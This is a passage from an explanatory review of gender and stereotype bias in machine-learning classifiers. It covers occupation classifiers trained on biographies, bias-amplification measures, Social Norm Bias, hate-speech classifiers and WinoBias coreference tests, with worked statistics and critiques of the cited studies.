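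They then compared two predictors of the ratio of women's TPR to men's: the pretrained model's preference for *she* or *he* with each job title, and the share of women among that job's biographies. A 10 per cent rise in the share of women went with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio, while a sizeable change in the pretrained preference went with a change of only 0.5 per cent. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also reports, from a similar experiment, that the share of women was the stronger predictor.

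So pretraining isn't necessary for the gaps. But Steed and colleagues also balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation's biographies, and the pretrained model's gaps hardly changed, which the explanation from odds doesn't predict. They report that this balancing affected only models without pretraining. Perhaps either pretraining or the training data is enough to sustain a gap, or perhaps the remaining differences in wording matter more than the numbers of men and women.

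If a model is given instructions instead of being trained on biographies, no new training data override what it learned earlier. In that setting, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found a correlation of at least 0.97 between the gender bias of pretrained models and the bias in their answers when they were prompted to reason step by step.

### When a model is more skewed than its data

Researchers speak of bias amplification when a model's output is more skewed than the data it learned from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it in programs that identify what people are doing in photographs. For an activity $o$ and a gender $g$, they calculated the share of people doing $o$ who have gender $g$, both in the training data, $b^*(o,g)$, and in the model's predictions, $\tilde b(o,g)$. Mean amplification is

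$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\ \sum_{o\,:\,b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \left[\tilde b(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\right],$$

where $|O|$ is the number of activities and $|G|$ the number of genders. Women made up 66 per cent of the people cooking in the training data and 84 per cent in the predictions. The average over all activities was 5 percentage points.

The model was guessing gender as well as activity, and this formula mixes the two kinds of error. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that a related model from the same work had labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men when 71.2 per cent were. Correcting that one proportion cut the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Their own formula therefore separates the two directions. For the influence of gender on the predicted task, it uses

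$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) - P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1),$$

which is the share of group $a$ to whom the model assigns task $t$ minus the share who really have it. They reverse the sign if the group and the task occur together less often than chance would give, then average over all pairs.

An occupation classifier doesn't output gender, so only this direction applies. In the surgeon example, 80 per cent of the men are surgeons, and the classifier with access to gender labels 84 per cent of them as surgeons. Among the women, 11 per cent are surgeons, and it labels 7 per cent as surgeons. The classifier's probabilities are exactly right, so the amplification of about 0.04 comes from turning them into labels. A woman with a 25 per cent chance of being a surgeon, for example, is always labelled a nurse.

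The measure is a poor guide to TPR gaps. An amplification of 0.04 accompanies a gap of 47 points. The classifier without access to gender has no gap, but it scores −0.11 because its predictions make men and women look more alike than they are. Wang and Russakovsky found a real case in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, which showed almost no amplification even though its false alarm rate differed widely between two racial groups.

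Much recent evidence comes from image generators. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares images of 20 occupations with US employment data and reports that four versions of Stable Diffusion under-represented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points. Women are 48 per cent of scientists but appeared in 1 to 18 per cent of the images. The shortfall was largest in occupations associated with women, where over-representing men reduces or reverses the existing skew, so the result is better described as a general tilt towards men than as an exaggeration of each occupation's skew. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that mostly male occupations almost always became more male, while in mostly female ones the Flux models more often increased the skew and the Stable Diffusion models more often reduced it. Both papers compare the images with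 the workforce, so neither shows that the generators are more skewed than their training data.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Bachoc and colleagues' analysis implies that longer training helps because it gives the model time to learn about the minority, while Subramonian and colleagues find that stopping early can reduce amplification. Both may be right, since they define the problem differently and study different models, but neither finding can safely be treated as a rule for text classifiers.

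### Is it wrong to use gender as evidence?

The case for using gender is that it makes the predictions more accurate. In the surgeon example, a classifier that couldn't see gender would get about 42 more female surgeons and male nurses right out of every 1,000 people, but about 105 fewer male surgeons and female nurses. The classifier that uses gender is also calibrated for both genders, so 70 per cent of the men it gives a 70 per cent chance of being surgeons are surgeons, and the same is true of the women.

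Calibration usually rules out equal TPRs when base rates differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. With the same threshold for both groups, 28.2 per cent of qualified people in one group and 52.6 per cent in the other fall below it. On this view, a TPR gap does not prove that the classifier has made a mistake about anyone.

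Romanov and colleagues object that many of the correlations behind such gaps are irrelevant to the job. They see no good reason for a mention of softball to lower the estimated probability that someone is a software engineer. This is too strong as a statistical claim, because if softball suggests that the person is a woman, and few women in the data are software engineers, the lower estimate is correct on average. The objection is more persuasive as a claim about what should count as a reason, since playing softball has no bearing on whether someone writes software.

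Using gender can still be an error if the odds or the labels are wrong. The odds in the corpus describe people with professional biographies on the web, and may not hold for the people the system will classify. It is reasonable to assume the labels are true when people state their own occupations, but a system trained on past hiring decisions may learn to reproduce discrimination accurately. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that such a system inherits more of the bias in its labels when its features reveal more about gender.

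De-Arteaga and colleagues invoke a duty not to compound past injustice, which would apply even if every number were correct. If discrimination kept women out of surgery, the 1:8 odds are partly its result, and a recruiter who relies on them passes over women because of that discrimination. The accuracy of the odds doesn't justify this, since the discrimination helped make them informative.

Not every gap is wrong under this principle. The classifier in the example also misses 38 per cent of male nurses, through the same calculation, but whether that compounds an injustice depends on why so few men are nurses. Someone who objects equally to both gaps needs a different principle, such as that people should not be made worse off by other people's choices.

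Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only where we would expect ordinary training on enough data to be fair. That leaves the moral question open, but for occupations the practical conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the person already has the occupation and a fuller biography would usually reveal it. In the example, with means of +2 and −2, ignoring gender closes the gap completely and lowers overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 98.5 to 97.7 per cent.

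## Do the gaps follow stereotypes or only gender ratios?

De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers do better on women, relative to men, in occupations with a higher percentage of women. That percentage comes from counting biographies, so it doesn't measure what people believe about an occupation. Testing whether the gaps follow stereotypes requires a separate measure of those beliefs, one that differs enough from the percentages to predict different gaps.

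### Four yardsticks

If errors arise because men and women have different odds of holding each occupation, the right comparison is with the share of women in each occupation's training biographies, because a classifier trained from scratch has no other information about how many women do each job.

National labour statistics cover the whole workforce, including people with no biography on the web. Researchers on language models rely heavily on American labour statistics to decide what is stereotypical, as Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, the published version of their study of everyday objects. These statistics show who does a job, but they cannot measure people's beliefs about who ought to do it.

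Psychologists measure beliefs more directly by asking people to rate jobs, or single words, on a scale from masculine to feminine. Surveys of stereotypes measure something slightly different. For example, Wang and colleagues asked respondents which associations Americans in general hold, rather than what the respondents themselves believed.

The conclusion can depend on what the models' behaviour is compared with. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave language models sentences with two occupations and an ambiguous pronoun, such as one in which a doctor phones a nurse because "she" is late. The models' choices of whom the pronoun referred to were closer to people's gender ratings of the occupations than to US labour statistics.

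Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found the same in stories. They had ten language models write 75 story openings about a character in each of 106 occupations and inferred the character's gender from the name. They ranked the occupations by the share of men among the characters and compared this ranking with human ratings from 2003 and with recent US labour statistics. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.65 against the ratings and 0.56 against the statistics. Leaving ties aside, the models agreed with the ratings on about 82 per cent of pairs and with the statistics on 78 per cent.

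All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the labour statistics, but a difference this small could come from how the two measures were made. For example, the labour statistics have a single figure for writers and authors, while the ratings treat them separately, so the statistics can't match any difference between the two. The ratings are also about twenty years older. Language models learn from text written over many decades, and the older ratings may fit better because they reflect the workforce that much of this text describes. The ten results also aren't independent, since the models come from three companies and presumably share much of their training text.

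### Why beliefs and ratios are hard to separate

People are good at estimating the share of women in a job. Garnham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the average estimates in their British survey and the actual gender ratios for 290 roles. For the 205 roles with reliable statistics, the correlation was 0.85. Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026), in *Gender representation begets gender representation*, asked 96 Americans to estimate the percentage of women in occupations from a list of 60, and their average estimates correlated with the real figures at 0.89.

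*The kernel of truth in gender stereotypes*, by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, reviews 57 studies of this kind from 1975 to 2021, covering personality, skills and attitudes as well as occupations. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude depending on the criterion* that people correctly judged which gender was higher in 85 per cent of 673 comparisons. Estimates averaged across a group of people correlated with the real differences at 0.77, and individuals' estimates at 0.54.

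Lourenco and colleagues also found a lower correlation, 0.64, for individual estimates. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, so the group average is closer to the real ratio than most people's own estimates are. This makes it harder to separate beliefs from ratios, because a stereotype is a shared belief and the group average is the natural way to measure it.

Beliefs and ratios also influence each other. Researchers at Northwestern and Bern compared views of men and women in several countries, using data collected 30 years apart, and found that beliefs about what women and men are like follow the roles each typically has at home and at work (*Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men*, Northwestern University, 2026). In the other direction, Lourenco and colleagues found that women expected a stronger sense of belonging in occupations they thought employed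 more women. In experiments with invented job advertisements, women were also more interested in jobs with a higher proportion of female employees. If such preferences affect real applications, beliefs about who does a job help maintain its gender ratio.

*What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, a follow-up to Garnham and colleagues' study, argues that people with fairly accurate beliefs about gender ratios are not necessarily stereotyping in the more negative senses that psychologists study. On that view, a classifier whose errors follow accurate beliefs is nearly the same as one whose errors follow the ratios themselves.

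People's estimates of occupations' gender ratios are systematically less extreme than the real ratios. In Garnham and colleagues' data, the average estimates ran from 15 to 84 per cent women, while the official ratios ran from 0 to 100. Eagly and Hall likewise found that people underestimate how unevenly men and women are distributed across occupations. A classifier that used people's estimates as its odds would therefore tend to have smaller gaps than one that used the real ratios, but the gap-share correlation could be the same for both.

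### The limits of the gap-share correlation

The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, and it doesn't change if every gap shifts by the same amount. Suppose three occupations are 10, 50 and 90 per cent women. A classifier with TPR gaps of −2, 0 and +2 points has a correlation of 1. So does a classifier with gaps of +1, +3 and +5, although it has a higher TPR for women than for men in all three occupations.

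Chen, Zhan and colleagues' stories are an example of such a shift. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men did so in only five. The models often made lawyers women, for instance. Yet the order of the occupations matched people's ratings fairly well. The order alone does not show that the models moved nearly every occupation towards women, so both the order and the totals are needed. For classifiers, the average gap and the RMS gap provide the information missing from the correlation.

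With 28 occupations, the correlation is also imprecise. The wide range around De-Arteaga and colleagues' 0.74 for scrubbed biographies comes from converting the correlation to a quantity with a roughly normal distribution,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Here $z$ is 0.95 and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ is 0.95 ± 0.39, which converts back to correlations from 0.51 to 0.87. At the lower end, the share of women would account for about a quarter of the variation in the gaps, and at the upper end for three quarters. The formula also assumes a random sample, but these 28 occupations are the most frequent ones in a web archive.

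Twenty-eight occupations are even less adequate for testing whether gender ratios or people's beliefs about occupations better predict the gaps. If the gaps depended only on gender ratios, and beliefs correlated with ratios at 0.85, then beliefs would correlate with the gaps at about 0.74 × 0.85 = 0.63 without having any influence of their own. A standard test for comparing correlations would distinguish this 0.63 from the 0.74 correlation between ratios and gaps only about three times in ten. Researchers would need about 95 occupations for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A high correlation between TPR gaps and human ratings is therefore no evidence that stereotypes matter unless the analysis accounts for gender ratios.

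### A test with occupations where the two diverge

A better test would use occupations that people are wrong about. Suppose two occupations are each half women in the training data, but people believe that one is 30 per cent women and the other 70. If errors follow only the ratios, both gaps should be close to zero. If they follow beliefs, the classifier should miss more of the women in the occupation people think of as male, and more of the men in the other. With many such occupations, researchers could fit

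$$\mathrm{Gap}_y = a + b\,S_y + c\,B_y + e_y,$$

where $S_y$ is the share of women in occupation $y$ in the training data, $B_y$ is the share people believe it to be, and $e_y$ is what neither explains. The coefficient $c$ measures how far the gap changes with people's beliefs among occupations with the same actual share.

Choosing the occupations this way greatly reduces how many are needed. If beliefs and ratios correlated at only 0.3 in the chosen set, and the correlation between gaps and gender shares were still 0.74, about 27 occupations would be as informative as 95 ordinary ones.

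Such occupations are hard to find. Garnham and colleagues list seven roles for which people's average estimate of the share of men was more than 50 percentage points above the official figure: tailor, barber, probation officer, hunter, archivist, curator and butler. But they consider the official figure questionable for all of these except barber, and even there the statistics may count barbers together with hairdressers. Britain's statistics office also withholds numbers that are too small to be reliable. It counted 6,305 male shoemakers and gave no figure for women, so women could have been anywhere from 0 to 43 per cent of the total. Choosing the occupations with the largest differences between beliefs and official ratios therefore tends to select those with unreliable statistics.

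Researchers can test whether a classifier's performance gaps follow gender ratios, because they can count the women in its training data exactly and also set their share. They could train the same classifier on samples in which women made up 30, 50 and 70 per cent of each occupation, while people's beliefs about the occupations stayed the same. A gap that changed with the sample would be following the ratio. If the gaps still matched people's beliefs at 50 per cent, there would have to be another cause, such as what a language model learned in pretraining. The match could also come from the biographies, since women in a job that people think of as male may describe themselves differently, so even this test wouldn't prove that the classifier had learned a stereotype.

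Some existing experiments come close to this. In Steed and colleagues' work, the share of women predicted the gaps better than a pretrained model's own associations did. This favours ratios over stereotypes, but they didn't measure people's associations. They also failed to shrink a pretrained model's gaps by balancing the data, which favours a cause other than ratios. Physicians are one occupation for which the two explanations probably predict different gaps. The occupation is evenly balanced, but Jourdan and colleagues' models gave women an advantage in it. If people still picture physicians as men, this counts against the stereotype explanation, although the researchers didn't measure what people believe.

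### Social Norm Bias

A TPR gap compares women with men, whereas *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, De-Arteaga, Mackey and colleagues, 2021) compares women with other women in the same occupation. It tests whether a classifier assigns a higher probability to "surgeon" when a woman surgeon's biography reads more like a man's. If so, a woman's chance of being classified correctly depends on how closely she fits the norms of a male-dominated profession, even if the classifier has the same TPR for women and men overall.

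To measure this, they trained a gender-norm scorer on scrubbed biographies from the Bias in Bios corpus. The scorer, a logistic regression on averaged word embeddings, estimates the probability that the original biography used *she*. A high score means the text resembles women's biographies. Training gave women and men equal total weight within each occupation, and the scorer was 68 per cent accurate.

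Next they took only the women in each occupation and compared the scores with the probability that the occupation classifier gave to the correct occupation. Here is an invented example with five female surgeons:

| Surgeon | Gender-norm score | Probability of "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.30 |

Cheng and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. With $d_i$ for the difference between a person's two ranks and $n$ for the number of people,

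$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 36}{5 \times 24} = -0.8 .$$

The negative sign means that the classifier is more confident about women whose biographies read like men's.

This gives one correlation for each of the 28 occupations. The researchers then correlated these 28 numbers, again by rank, with the share of women in each occupation. The result, which can be called the norm correlation, is positive if women who write like men do better in mostly male occupations and women who write like other women do better in mostly female ones.

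The researchers tested several methods for reducing gender gaps in classifiers. In the table, "equal weights" means women and men in each occupation counted equally in training. "Separate thresholds" means they adjusted the cut-off for each gender after training. "Adversarial" means adversarial training directed at the classifier's predictions instead of its vectors. The last column shows the same calculation with a scorer that ignores words relevant to the occupation.

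| Representation | Method | RMS TPR gap | Norm correlation | Without occupation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Equal weights | 7.8 points | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Bag of words | Separate thresholds | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Bag of words | Adversarial | 14 points | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings | Equal weights | 6.1 points | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Word embeddings | Separate thresholds | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
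| Word embeddings | Adversarial | 15 points | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT | Equal weights | 11 points | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| BERT | Separate thresholds | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |

Separate thresholds closed the TPR gap completely but did not change the norm correlation. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.65 would find surgeons A, B and D. Lowering it to 0.55 for women would add C and raise women's TPR, but the five women would stay in the same order, with E last. An employer who checked only the TPR gap would miss the norm correlation.

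Adversarial training lowered the norm correlation most for the two simpler representations, but left them with the largest gaps of any method tested. With word embeddings, the reductions method, which retrains the classifier with changing penalties for errors, left a much smaller gap of 3.5 points. Its norm correlation was slightly higher than with adversarial training, at 0.59, and its accuracy was lower, at 88 per cent compared with 97.

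In the rows for equal weights, the norm correlation hardly fell for the bag of words and fell only slightly for word embeddings, even though equal weights remove the difference in occupation odds between men and women. Overlapping vocabulary is a likely reason. Words such as *children* can make a female surgeon's biography look more like a nurse's, regardless of the odds.

### Norms, stereotypes and job vocabulary

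Cheng and colleagues checked whether their scorer had learned something people would recognise as gendered. They took 600 English words that American undergraduates had rated from feminine to masculine, and compared each rating with the word's weight in the scorer, calculated as the cosine between the word's embedding and the scorer's vector of coefficients. The rank correlation was 0.68.

That is good evidence that the scorer tracks gender as people perceive it, but weaker evidence that it tracks stereotypes. The most strongly gendered words on the list include *wife*, *husband*, *princess* and *prince*, which are gendered by definition. The embeddings also came from general text, so some of the agreement may come from that text rather than the biographies.

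Cheng and colleagues chose the word "norm" because it covers more than stereotypes. A mention of a women's college suggests that the subject is a woman because women attend such colleges, not because of any prejudice about them. The researchers looked for gendered words that might explain differences between classifiers in six very unbalanced occupations, and found *mom*, *wife*, *mother* and *husband* in one comparison and *girls*, *romance* and *daughter* in another. Most of these words are proxies for gender or family life. A classifier that penalises a female surgeon for mentioning her husband treats her unfairly, but this may be because the word marks her as a woman, not because of a stereotype that wives make poor surgeons.

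The check in the last column of the table addresses another objection, that some gendered words are also relevant to an occupation. The scorer gave *computer* a slight masculine weight, for example, but the word is legitimately useful for identifying software engineers. Cheng and colleagues defined a word as relevant to an occupation if it was significantly more frequent in the biographies of women in that occupation than in those of other women, and the same was true among men. They then trained a new scorer for each occupation on only the irrelevant words, about 40 per cent of the vocabulary. These scorers were 61 per cent accurate on average, and their weights correlated with the human ratings at 0.58.

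The norm correlation shrank in every case. For the simpler representations it was still 0.52 and 0.60 with separate thresholds, so occupational vocabulary doesn't explain the whole pattern. For BERT it was close to zero with every method tested. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the trends are the same as before. That is fair for the simpler models but not for BERT, whose original correlation of 0.46 could be entirely due to words that are legitimate evidence of the occupation.

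The results also don't establish that BERT ignores gender norms. With 28 occupations, a correlation of −0.04 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.35. The scorers without occupation words are less accurate, which weakens any correlation calculated from them. The definition of relevance is also broad. If *caring* is more frequent among nurses of both genders, it counts as relevant to nursing, so the check removes a word that many people would consider part of the stereotype of a nurse. The method can't separate a stereotype from how people in an occupation describe themselves when the two match.

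Like the gap-share correlation, the norm correlation does not measure how strong the preferences are. It would be identical if the correlation within every occupation were ten times smaller. Among female professors, the correlation between the gender-norm score and the classifier's confidence was only 0.10 for the bag of words and −0.02 for word embeddings, with separate thresholds. For professors' biographies with nonbinary pronouns, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.29, but the sample is too small to support a comparison.

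### Which errors do people consider stereotypical?

In Wang and colleagues' survey, about 20 people judged each of 80 everyday objects. More than half of the people judging considered 13 of the objects stereotypical, including handbags and wine glasses for women and ties and trucks for men. Nobody considered 18 others stereotypical, including keyboards. Zhao and colleagues had earlier cited an image program's tendency to detect keyboards in pictures of men as an example of bias.

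When respondents explained why an object was stereotypical, 45 per cent of their reasons were observations, such as women often carrying handbags. Another 22 per cent were about roles, such as women cooking while men go out to work, and only 3 per cent were rules about what men or women should do. Much of what people call a stereotype is therefore a belief about frequencies, which is another reason stereotypes and gender ratios overlap.

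Statistics were still a poor way to identify stereotypes. In a second survey, people judged 600 objects, and more than half of the respondents considered 249 of them stereotypical. Wang and colleagues compared these with the 249 objects that had the most bias amplification by Zhao and colleagues' formula. Only 124 objects were on both lists, when a random choice would have given about 103. For the 249 stereotypical objects, the formula's result matched people's judgement of the gender in 57 per cent of cases, little better than chance. Among the first 80 objects, the formula linked ovens and wine glasses with men, but people linked them with women. A developer who reduced the measured amplification could therefore cause more of the errors that people find stereotypical.

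Gender ratios are a much better substitute for beliefs about occupations than these statistics are for beliefs about objects, so the result doesn't discredit the correlation between performance gaps and gender shares. But it is a reason to check any such substitute against people's judgments.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether stereotypical errors do more harm than others. They showed 600 people a page of image search results in which some images were wrongly labelled. Some participants saw women mislabelled as being with an oven, some saw men with the same error, and others saw women mislabelled as being with a bowl. For some participants, the objects were a hair dryer and a toothbrush instead of an oven and a bowl. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs about women, their attitudes towards them and how they described people in new pictures. They found no significant differences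 between the groups. However, a single page of search results is little exposure, and Wang and colleagues think that any such effects are probably slow and spread out.

People did find some errors more personally harmful than others. In a separate experiment, 100 participants rated the harm of different errors on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that fit a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral errors and 0.73 points higher than errors that contradicted a stereotype. Men's ratings hardly differed. In a larger experiment with 300 people and 60 objects, women again rated errors that fit a stereotype as worse than errors that contradicted one, by 0.25 points, but men rated the contradicting errors as worse, by 0.34 points. Errors involving objects that people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man, seem to explain the men's reaction. Wang and colleagues suggest that this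 reaction may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and doubt that developers should try to accommodate it.

No one in these experiments was looking for a job, but a recruiter who used such a classifier to search for surgeons would miss a female surgeon whether it labelled her a nurse or an architect. The TPR gap would therefore matter to her career even if it had nothing to do with stereotypes. She might be more offended by being labelled a nurse, which would be a reason to care whether errors follow stereotypes.

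## Do errors follow stereotypes in other tasks and for other groups?

People's beliefs about occupations match real gender ratios so closely that studies of biographies can hardly separate the two. Hate-speech detection allows a more direct test, because researchers have asked people what they think of the groups that hateful posts attack. Social media platforms use hate-speech classifiers to decide which posts to remove. A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags as hateful, and a false negative is a hateful post that it misses.

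### Warmth and competence

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) uses the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology which holds that people judge groups mainly on warmth (whether members seem friendly and trustworthy) and competence (whether they seem capable). According to an earlier version of the paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), Americans tend to see Christians as warm and competent, rich people as competent but cold, elderly people as warm but incompetent, and homeless people as neither warm nor competent.

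Using two scales makes it possible to compare very different groups but loses detail. For example, beliefs that one group is violent and another dishonest would both count as low warmth.

In the first of three studies, 857 American adults rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on scales from 1 to 8. Ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness were combined into a warmth score, and the rating of intelligence served as the competence score. They then read 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, and marked those they considered hate speech.

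Participants marked 3 per cent more of the posts about a group for each extra point of competence they gave it. Over the whole scale, that comes to about 23 per cent more, or roughly 3.7 posts out of seven instead of 3. Warmth made no significant difference. The effect may be smaller for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose posts that trained annotators had disagreed about. Political views could also influence both the ratings and the labels, since the groups included liberals and communists.

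Davani and colleagues also report that participants disagreed with each other less about groups they considered more competent. The odds of disagreement were about 25 per cent lower for each point of perceived competence. This result is uncertain because the published formula for disagreement counts the people who gave the same label, which is agreement. Either the formula contains a mistake or the effect is in the opposite direction.

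### How beliefs could reach a classifier

A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, including any effect of the annotators' beliefs, and taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily cancel that effect. Suppose each annotator has a 50 per cent chance of marking a borderline post as hateful if it attacks a group they respect, and a 40 per cent chance if it attacks a group they respect less. If three annotators vote independently, the chances of a majority marking it as hateful are 50 and 35 per cent, so the gap grows from ten points to fifteen. A classifier trained on these labels would miss more of the hatred directed at the less respected group. Testing it against labels produced the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels would contain the same errors.

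To look for such effects in real training data, Davani and colleagues turned to the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of 27,665 posts. Eighteen trained annotators had labelled it, with at least three people judging each post. The researchers had no ratings of groups from these annotators, so they estimated how English text portrays each group, using word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The competence score of a group word $s$ is its average similarity to a dictionary $D_c$ of 192 words about competence:

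$$\mathrm{Competence}(s) = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{w \in D_c} \cos(v_s, v_w).$$

A dictionary of 184 words gives the warmth score in the same way. *Man* scored highest on competence, at 0.22, and *elder* scored highest on warmth, at 0.19.

Annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with high scores. But they marked fewer posts as hateful when the groups scored high on competence, whereas participants in the first study had marked more. One explanation is that the annotators, mostly young, educated liberals, had learned to watch for hatred of groups that are often targeted. Another is that Gab's users actually wrote more hateful posts about groups that score low on competence. Either way, the effect of competence changes direction between the two studies, so together they don't show that annotators' beliefs about groups led to the labels.

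### Which harmless posts classifiers flag

In the third study, the researchers trained three classifiers on the corpus. Two used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and the third was a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler method that used word counts. The researchers trained each classifier 100 times on a random 80 per cent of the posts and tested it on the rest. BERT always flagged harmless posts that mentioned bisexual people, but rarely flagged harmless posts about Buddhists. The table shows how much each kind of error changed for every extra point of warmth or competence.

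| Classifier | False positives, by warmth | False positives, by competence | False negatives, by warmth | False negatives, by competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −8% | −20% | −4% | −10% |
| RoBERTa | −4% | −14% | not significant | +5% |
| SVM | −5% | −9% | not significant | −9% |

All three classifiers made more false positives about groups that text portrays as cold or incompetent. The results for false negatives are mixed.

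The size of these effects depends on what one point in the scores represents. If it is a full unit of cosine similarity, BERT would make only about 5 per cent fewer false positives about a group with a competence score of 0.22 than about one with a score of 0. If the researchers rescaled the scores, the difference could be several times larger. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because each post appeared in the test data about 20 times per classifier and the analysis treated every appearance as a new observation.

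Annotators had labelled a larger share of the posts about groups stereotyped as less competent as hateful. A classifier trained for accuracy would learn this difference and wrongly flag more harmless posts about those groups, just as an occupation classifier mislabels female surgeons. The false positives may therefore follow the proportion of hateful posts about each group, and match the stereotype only because that proportion does. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need groups that attract equal proportions of hateful posts but are stereotyped differently.

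The proportions also affect the false negatives, because Davani and colleagues divided the number of missed hateful posts by all the posts about a group, not just the hateful ones. A classifier has more chances to miss hateful posts about a group when they make up a larger share of the posts about it, which could explain the results for BERT and the SVM without any stereotype. These groups also have a smaller share of harmless posts that could be wrongly flagged. The same calculation therefore tends to lower their false-positive rates, which makes the false-positive result more convincing than the false-negative one.

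### Paired sentences

When two sentences differ only in the group they mention, other differences in content can't explain why a classifier labels them differently. Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection*, gave hate-speech classifiers 300 pairs of sentences about gender or race, in English and Portuguese. They counted a classifier as potentially biased if it gave the two sentences of a pair different labels. One classifier flagged a remark about people who march in Gay Pride parades but not the same remark about Christmas parades.

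That rule is too strict for hate speech, where the right answer can depend on the group. A warning about robbers draws on a prejudice when the neighbourhood is Mexican, but not when it is Canadian. But the classifier flagged the Canadian version and passed the Mexican one. A better test would use sentences whose right answer doesn't depend on the group.

WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences, tests whether errors follow stereotypes about occupations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, designed it for programs that identify whom a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, a physician hires a secretary because "he" is overwhelmed with clients, and a paired sentence uses "she" instead. The pronoun refers to the physician in both, so the first sentence agrees with the occupational stereotype and the second conflicts with it. A program passes if it is equally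 accurate on both kinds of sentence.

WinoBias allows a cleaner comparison than biographies can. Each of its sentences appears with both a male and a female pronoun, and the right answer is the same in both versions, so gender doesn't help a model find it. Women's and men's biographies differ in more than their pronouns, and gender is useful evidence of a person's occupation.

All three programs Zhao and colleagues tested failed the test. On sentences that require some world knowledge, like the one about the physician, a neural network had an F1 of 76.0 out of 100 when the sentences agreed with the stereotype and 49.4 when they conflicted with it. A program with hand-written rules scored 76.7 and 37.5.

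The network's training text was a likely cause, since men made up over 80 per cent of the people it referred to with gendered pronouns. When the researchers hid names, added a copy of the text with the genders swapped and used word embeddings treated to reduce gender bias, the network's difference fell from 26.6 points to 1.1. This is good evidence that the errors came from patterns in text. But WinoBias defines its stereotypes from American labour statistics, so it can't show whether those patterns match what people believe.

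A separate paper also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) compared programs' gender preferences for occupations with the share of women in each occupation and in mentions of it in news text. For a rule-based program, the correlation was 0.55 with the workforce figures and 0.87 with the text figures. For a neural program, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.35. Women made up 38.5 per cent of American managers and 5.2 per cent of the mentions of managers in the text, but none of the programs ever identified a manager as a woman.

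The rule-based program used the text counts directly, so a high correlation is unsurprising. But the manager example shows how a program can be much more skewed than the workforce. Writers had already underrepresented women, and the program then turned a probability into a definite answer.

A model that passes one such test may still fail another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports on 16 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Six showed no significant gender bias on Rudinger and colleagues' sentences, but three of these preferred gender stereotypes on another test, StereoSet. The correlation between the sizes of the models' biases on the two tests was only 0.38.

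### Text that is harder to read

If a model relies on stereotypes when it is uncertain, making a sentence harder to understand should lower accuracy more when the right answer conflicts with the stereotype. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding mistakes typical of English learners to WinoBias sentences: wrong or missing articles and prepositions, wrong verb forms, and misspellings. Both sentences in each pair got the same mistakes, so they still differed only in the pronoun.

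The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 3.2 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table gives the range of their accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Words with errors | Loss when the sentence agrees with the stereotype | Loss when it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1–1.4 | 2.5–3.9 |
| 20% | 2.9–3.3 | 5.9–7.3 |
| 30% | 3.5–5.8 | 8.7–11.3 |

The widely different losses of 3.5 to 5.8 and 8.7 to 11.3 points come from the most heavily damaged text. Real learners usually make mistakes in 10 to 20 per cent of their words, so the middle row is a better guide to the largest loss most of them would experience.

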